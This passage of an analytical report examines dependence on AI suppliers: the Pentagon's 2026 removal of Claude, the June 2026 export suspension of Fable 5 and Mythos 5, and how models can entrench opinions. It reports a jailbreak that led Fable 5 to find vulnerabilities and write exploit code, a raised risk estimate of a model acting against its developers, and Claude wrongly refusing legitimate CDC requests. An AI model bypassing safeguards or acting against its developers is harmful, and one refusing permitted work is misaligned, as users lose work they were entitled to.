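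Some developers already tell reviewers more than they tell the public. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of a risk report on Mythos Preview, but made it available to its own technical staff and promised it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask those reviewers to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an independent research group, were consistent with its view that the model was well below Anthropic's own researchers in its ability to do AI research. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that the model would cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The estimate rose from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

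Anthropic's new estimate is an admission against its own interest, which makes it more credible than a purely favourable report would be. But the company still decides what to remove from the text and which reviewers see it. A reviewer who objects may lose access to the next model, and the public cannot know how many potential critics never received the text.

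## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to replace the AI model it relied on, which the hypothetical hospital could not afford to do. It had installed Anthropic's Claude in its classified systems, then fell out with the company over how the department could use the model. In March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Few large organisations have had to change models this publicly, which makes the removal a useful test of how much switching costs.

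### How Claude became the only approved model

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted the model inside those networks.

One Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, in March 2025. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

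Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. A rival could outperform Claude on public tests and still be unable to replace it there, because it had not been through the same security process. Claude had a head start with a military customer, as light-water reactors did with the Navy, though it had held its position for less than two years. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they discovered this dependence on Claude.

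### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The department had agreed to a usage policy that let it use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

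Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out.

The Pentagon replied that there were many grey areas in what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company. It said that once the military buys a tool, it has its own procedures for deciding how to use it, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026). Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to needing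 a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation.

The military's use of Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the dispute worse. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior official who said an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. The department took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. In court, however, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

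On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer issued the removal order.

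Even so, Trump gave the department six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage, but it makes sense if the department could not replace Claude immediately. A senior official had told Axios in mid-February that there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

### What the department had to replace

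Installing a different model was the easy part of replacing Claude. Scientific American reported that a swap would take minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine it was simple. Palantir had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but the claim is plausible. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon. A program that sends a report to one language model for a summary can usually send it to another, so a model is much easier to replace than a system like Horizon, which held the accounts of thousands of branches.

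Security approval took longer because any replacement had to pass strict reviews before it could be used on classified systems. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department's own rules caused much of this delay, so the department could have avoided some of it by approving a second model earlier.

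The department and its contractors also had to rebuild whatever they had designed around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Prompts written for one model do not always work as well on another. An instruction that makes one model list every vehicle in a report might make another list only the tanks, so someone has to rerun the old tasks, compare the answers and rewrite the prompts that fail.

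Staff also had to relearn the work. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users were the most exposed because they had built the most customised workflows. The hospital faced the same problem with discharge letters, but its doctors could test a rival before deciding to switch, which the Pentagon had not done.

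The removal also hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the California court that government contractors had lost contracts, and that some had to re-engineer their products to keep their military work. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But an agency can turn off a model before finding a replacement. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

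### What had moved by September

The 180 days ended on 1 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory had set the same deadline for its contractors, but TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, described it as earlier than the Pentagon's own, so other parts of the department may have had longer.

According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Russian business site BFM.ru had reported the same 90% on 26 August. Both figures are round numbers and may not measure the same things, but they suggest that the last tenth was slow to move. In his reported remarks, Michael did not identify the remaining systems or say what the change had cost. Even a published cost figure would probably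 leave out the hours that staff spent learning a new model and any errors they missed during the switch.

It is also unclear whether the replacements are better. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the break with Anthropic and had good reason to praise the result. Another official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. That official blamed the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, so the remark is weak evidence about the models.

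The department was not locked in to Claude under Schön and colleagues' strict definition, because it replaced most of its use of Claude in about six months. But conditions for switching were unusually favourable. The order came from the top, so no manager had to show that switching was worth the money. Several rivals had models of similar quality and wanted the business. Claude was also used mostly to summarise information, and a model that carried out long tasks on its own across many systems would have been harder to replace.

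The department may also have become more dependent on Palantir. In March it made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Palantir can now change the model inside Maven without moving the analysts, data and procedures, but removing Maven would mean moving all of them.

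The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with exceptional hacking ability. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The administration was still divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A customer can easily switch between models that do the same job, but it has no substitute when only one supplier has the ability it wants.

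### What the government feared from its supplier

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Evidence in the California lawsuit undermined much of this fear. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that once it delivers the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. This arrangement gave the Pentagon more protection than most customers of closed models have. Those customers lose the model if the supplier's service stops, as the suspension of two other Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

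The government then relied on a different concern, that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. This is harder to dismiss because no audit can rule out a rare hidden behaviour. But it applies to every supplier of closed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it could not be trusted, and cited the company's criticism of the department in the press.

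### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic fought two cases because Hegseth had designated it a risk under two different laws. According to its brief in the second case (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in California and the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the § 3252 designation did not meet that law's requirements, because the law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and nothing in the record gave reason to expect Anthropic to do that. The ruling also blocked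 Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government won on one separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the central point of the decision is the distinction between dropping a supplier and punishing it.

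In the Washington case, No. 26-1049, however, the court of appeals upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

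The court's majority gave less weight to deliberate sabotage than to the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also mentioned the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

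Lin's ruling describes how the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. This was less serious than a failure in combat would be, but it shows that a customer can discover a model's restrictions when the model refuses a request. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can misclassify a legitimate one as dangerous, without the developer or the customer knowing beforehand that it would. Replacing Claude removed the dispute over the contract, but OpenAI's or Google's model could fail the same way.

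The two rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws and the Washington court did not revive the wider bans. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against criticism, while Katsas and Rao thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the government considered essential. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court for review.

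The difference between the laws matters to contractors. Government lawyers told the California court that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin struck down, so contractors cannot assume they also apply to the one that survived.

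### Purchasing terms as a remedy

In April 2025, before these events, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-22, in which it told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should cover the transfer of knowledge to the agency, the portability of data and models, and transparent pricing.

However, the memorandum does not apply to AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system. Such systems include those used for intelligence and for commanding military forces, so the exclusion covers the work for which the Pentagon depended most on Claude. The memorandum was also issued after Claude had entered the classified networks.

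Terms like these would have made only part of the Pentagon's switch easier. Developers of closed models are unlikely to hand over their parameters, so portability mostly means that customers can keep their data, prompts, workflows and test results in a form that works elsewhere. With a good set of past tasks and correct answers, the department could have checked each replacement model for Maven faster. But it would still have needed security approval for a second model, and analysts would still have had to learn that model's weaknesses. Transparent pricing protects customers when a supplier raises its prices, which was not the problem here.

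The Pentagon's later terms dealt instead with control over how it could use AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. If all suppliers accept the clause, the department can switch between them without renegotiating what it may do. But the clause also excludes suppliers that refuse it, leaving fewer to switch to. And it cannot stop a model from refusing a task, because refusals come from training. To address refusals, the department would need terms that let it test for them before deployment and require the supplier to correct them.

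The clause may not settle the argument over limits either. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the department's demand, but after a backlash from staff and the public it added protections against surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted.

Agreeing in advance on how to end the contract might have helped more. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it wanted another supplier. The department used a rarely invoked security law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. The original contract could have required Anthropic to continue service for six months and help the next supplier, without a threat or a lawsuit.

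Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, because even without a falling-out with Anthropic, that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Keeping an alternative ready works like insurance. Suppose it costs $3 million a year to keep a second model approved, connected and tested, and an unprepared switch would cost $30 million more than a prepared one. The second model is then worth paying for if the chance of a forced switch is above 10% a year. But staff have to use it for some of their real work, or they will not know its faults when they need it. A department with four suppliers under contract could still depend on one of them if it sent nearly all its work to one model, as many firms on Azure did.

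## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, but Anthropic's other customers lost its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single evening in June 2026. The US government ordered the suspension, which neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted. It showed that a closed model is available only as long as the supplier's government allows it, which customers rarely consider when they compare suppliers.

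### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

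The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know the nationality of every user, including those in the United States, and it could not reliably check this in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

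On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, while foreign organisations in the Mythos 5 programme were still waiting for access. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

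### The bypass behind the order

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get around its safeguards) and use its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this fear to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

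Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed no special capabilities. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, in response to a complaint about its own product. Officials could also reasonably have worried that one bypass meant there were others, and wanted time to look for them.

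Outsiders had little information about the reasons for the order. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the defence think tank RUSI objects that a small group is deciding who may use these models, on national-security grounds and on terms that others cannot see.

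This secrecy made it harder for customers to respond. A firm that expects to lose a model for three days should probably wait, while one that expects to lose it for a year should start rebuilding its software. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell which was more likely. In earlier cases the developer withheld the information that customers needed, but here Anthropic may not have had that information itself.

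Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned in July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had tested the model in early June would have needed to repeat some of its tests.

### What customers lost

All of Anthropic's other models kept working, as did its rivals' models. New requests went to older models such as Opus 4.8, while sessions already under way ended in errors, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most customers could therefore go back to a model they had been using the week before. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much that relied on it. It also scored only slightly higher than Opus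 4.8 on tests.

For many firms, the sudden interruption probably mattered more than the drop in quality. Suppose Fable 5 is worth £1,000 a day more to a company than Opus 4.8. Going without it for 19 days costs £19,000. But if the company wrote the name "Fable 5" into dozens of programs, and those programs fail for two days, costing £40,000 a day, the total rises to £99,000. The company could have avoided four-fifths of that loss by making the model's name easy to change.

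The best available spending figures are from July, the month after the suspension. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, estimates the use of AI models from the bills of 70,000 businesses. Its figures, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), put Opus 4.8 first with 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3% and then Fable 5. Willison, a programmer, thinks Fable 5's price made it less popular. Some firms may also have hesitated to rely on a model that had just disappeared, and the figures don't show how much each reason mattered. They suggest that few businesses considered Fable 5 indispensable, even when it was available.

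Mythos 5 was harder to replace because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But the order did not cover Mythos Preview, the company's earlier hacking model, so organisations with access to that model could presumably return to it.

June was therefore a mild test of dependence. Losing every Claude model would have forced customers to change suppliers, as the Pentagon did, but without the six months it had. Losing every American model would have left them with far fewer alternatives. The government's influence also extended beyond Anthropic. That same month, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* counts twelve days before everyone else got OpenAI's new models. This delay did less damage than the Anthropic order because it did not interrupt anything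 people were already using.

### Britain asks for an exemption

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* notes that Britain has no frontier model of its own. Downing Street spent several days asking Washington to exempt British users from the order. On 16 June, Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, cited a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of an exemption. American officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the rules for everyone than for one ally, and they did relax them for everyone in the case of Fable 5.

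The global shutdown may have helped Britain, because American businesses had also lost Fable 5 and shared its interest in getting the model back quickly. If Anthropic develops a reliable way to check users' nationality, a future order could leave Americans unaffected, and foreign users might then wait much longer. Something similar happened on a small scale when Mythos 5 partially returned, with American organisations getting access first.

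On 7 July the House of Commons science committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, citing the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had a different emphasis, telling the committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that Britain should build "leverage" in parts of the AI supply chain instead of making all of it at home. He argued that giving up frontier models would itself weaken security, for example in defence. Leverage would help if the United States needed something from Britain badly enough to keep the models available, but the refusal in June suggests that Britain did not yet have enough of it. The June decision was not the last of its kind. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses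 ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had reversed its block on British officials testing new models.

### Estimating the cost of losing access

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had asked the business department for an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to frontier models. The software company Lumenova AI summarises the report in *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). The review covers the effect on British firms of waiting a few weeks for a new model while competitors elsewhere use it. It also covers the security risk that foreign users of the newest models might find and exploit weaknesses in British systems before they were repaired. The government expected an answer within weeks.

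The June suspension provides little evidence for the economic part. Losing Fable 5 did not put British firms behind American ones, because American firms lost it too. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how much better the next model will be, how quickly competitors would benefit from it and how long the restriction would last. Information Matters describes Anthropic's eighteen days and OpenAI's twelve as the "measured cost" of British dependence, but converting days into a cost requires an estimate of what each day is worth.

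Computer Weekly reported on 5 November that ten of eleven British government AI tools relied on American companies' models, and that the government was withholding its continuity plans. That count does not show how much work would stop without those models. A tool that summarises meetings could fail for a month with little harm, but one that helps decide urgent cases could not. Some of the ten might also be able to switch to other models within a day.

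The continuity plans would help answer those questions. The government may have good reason not to publish them in full, since a list of services without a backup would interest an attacker. But it could say how many of the tools have a backup model and when staff last tested the backups, without naming the vulnerable tools. Without that information, Parliament cannot tell whether the plans would work. A paper described by the University of Surrey (2026) proposes that governments include the loss of frontier AI in their national risk registers and purchasing terms, which would at least make someone responsible for preparing for it.

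### Backups that would have worked in June

The research firm Forrester argues in *Total Recall* that the underlying problem is reliance on a single source, not American government oversight. It recommends listing every task tied to one named model, adding software that can route requests to different suppliers, and testing a replacement before it is needed. A company's programs would send their requests to this software, which would choose the model. When Fable 5 was suspended, staff would then have had to change one setting instead of dozens of programs.

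Opus 4.8 was still available as a replacement in June, so a tested second supplier would have added little for most customers. It would have been essential if the order had covered every Claude model. If the United States restricted all its developers at once, only a second supplier from another country would help, so Forrester suggests looking in other regions.

Testing is the expensive part of switching models, and automatic switching makes it easy to skip. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their validation procedures, promises to customers and data-handling rules before they send work to another model. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors would at least notice if the discharge-letter system stopped working, and they could write the letters themselves. If the system switched unnoticed to an untested model, it might keep producing letters, but with errors the doctors had not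 learned to expect.

A model that users run themselves would have kept working throughout June, since nobody in Washington or at Anthropic could have switched it off. According to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, The Economist argued that no country can realistically build its own frontier AI, so governments should build data centres and keep "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models". In June, however, a customer who had prepared such a model would probably have used Opus 4.8 anyway if it gave better answers, so a self-run model is mainly useful as protection against a much wider loss of access.

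Where the backup model runs also matters. The Next Web (2026) reports that about 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the very large cloud platforms in 2023/24. A few American companies dominate that market. A council that runs its backup model on a rented American server is protected against an order restricting Claude, but not against one restricting cloud services. For full protection, it would need its own machines or a provider outside American control, in either case with enough spare capacity to take over the work.

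A contractual notice period would have given customers almost no protection. If Anthropic had promised a British bank 90 days' warning before withdrawing a model, it could not have kept that promise without breaking American law, because the order took effect at once. At best, the bank might have received some compensation. Notice periods are much more useful when a supplier retires an old model or raises its prices, because the supplier controls the timing.

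Only the American government could have given useful notice in June. The Surrey paper proposes that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A government that fears an imminent cyberattack is unlikely to promise to wait 90 days before acting, so a broad guarantee might fail just when an ally needed it. A narrower guarantee seems more realistic, such as one that lets hospitals and other essential services keep the models they already use but leaves Washington free to restrict new ones. In June this would have preserved access to Opus 4.8, which the order did not restrict anyway, but it would also protect Britain if a later order went further.

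## How models can entrench practices and opinions

A second AI supplier can keep a hospital running if it loses its first model, but is less help if every model on the market encourages the same way of working. A practice or opinion could spread to all the models through a feedback loop, in which models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models suggest, and developers train later models on what those people then write.

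Suppose 60% of a country's doctors like to see patients two weeks after they leave hospital, and 40% prefer four weeks. A model trained on their discharge letters drafts new ones and always suggests two weeks, the more common choice. If half of the doctors who prefer four weeks accept the suggestion, 80% of new letters will say two weeks. The next model, trained on those letters, will also suggest two weeks. If the doctors who accepted the first suggestion were only saving time, they still prefer four weeks, and the figure will stay at 80%. If the drafts changed their minds, only 20% of doctors now prefer four weeks. Half of those will accept the next model's suggestion, and the figure will rise to 90%. Retraining therefore keeps making the common choice more common only if the models change what people would choose without them.

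### A mathematical model of the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI adviser and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps measuring it, with some random error. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

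The trouble comes from double counting. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and it expresses even more confidence in its next report.

Let N be the number of participants, counting the AI as one. Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's view, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer when

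(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1.

If 100 people each supply one unit of confidence and λ1 is 0.2, the AI's report carries 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. If λ2 is 0.1, each person gets 2 units back, so confidence has doubled although nobody has measured anything new. It doubles again on the next round, while fresh measurements add only a steady amount, so the random errors in the earliest measurements soon outweigh all later evidence. If λ2 were 0.04, each person would get back only 0.8 units, the repeated confidence would fade, and the measurements would lead the group to the right answer. In Qiu and colleagues' test runs, the group approached the truth when the left-hand side of the formula was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

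With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1 to meet the condition if the AI adds up everyone's confidence. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. If the AI averages the 100 users' confidence instead, λ1 is 0.01, and lock-in requires λ2 to exceed 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Many people might do that on a question about medicine or tax, but probably fewer would on politics or religion.

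If a personalized AI adviser learns from only one user, N is 2 and lock-in requires λ1 × λ2 to exceed 1, so at least one of the two must give the other's view more weight than its own. Personalized models could preserve differences between people, but Qiu and colleagues point out that each user could still become trapped in a private echo chamber.

The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users. It also assumes that nobody learns to discount repeated information, though developers may be able to train AIs to do so. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training language models to give less weight to reports derived from earlier reports. In a simulated loop, this training reduced drift and two related errors by 65–77% for one family of models and 79–91% for another. The people in the loop were also simulated,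 so it is unclear how much the training would help with real users.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next tried the loop with opinions instead of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The opinions came from a Reddit forum and concerned four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and issued a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on all four subjects ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Views on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved from an average near 0.5 to around 0.9.

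This simulation is weak evidence about real people. One AI model played every part, and the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. How often the simulated people moved to cautious middle positions also varied with the AI model used, so the result partly reflects the choice of model. Groups that include humans may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost variety, while groups of humans and AIs balanced creativity and variety better.

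Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used AI to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones below. Concepts on the same small branch count as similar. The diversity score for a set of messages ranges from 0, if its concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

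If people's ideas were converging, diversity should have fallen over the year. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both changes were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. A new version has learned from more recent human text, so if the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster after a switch. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches they could study. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, however, only two of the six measures fell significantly. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were significant, and the fall in the main measure was not.

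Looking for a sudden change at a known date helps rule out slow trends, such as a shift in who uses the website. It cannot isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because a new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways. The new version may refuse more political questions, or be better at a task that attracts thousands of similar requests. Either change would narrow the range of concepts even if the developer had trained the model on no recent text. The messages also record what people wanted help with, which is different from what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

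A developer could run a much better test by training two versions of a model, one with text written since chatbots became common and one without, assigning them to users at random, and surveying the users' opinions for a year. Outsiders cannot do this, and they usually cannot even find out how much recent text a model learned from, because companies disclose less about training data than about any other subject. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the further problem that researchers may no longer be able to find a population whose behaviour AI has not influenced.

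### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Models can also make decisions more alike without any feedback loop. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The familiar worry is that one flaw will affect all of them at once, as a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure.

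"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own reviewers or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. Suppose that when both firms use their own reviewers, the people they hire score 86 out of 100 on average. If one firm adopts the algorithm, its average rises to 90 and the other's falls to 83. If both adopt it, they average 84. Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and average 84 instead of 86.

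When two firms share a ranking algorithm, the firm that chooses second is worse off. It gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate reviewer would give it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. If the algorithm has underrated a strong candidate, both firms miss that person.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the value of each hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the reviewers, sharing it is better for everyone. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings, and under one standard assumption monoculture makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The average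 quality of hires is therefore probably a smaller concern than who gets rejected.

### Rejection by every employer

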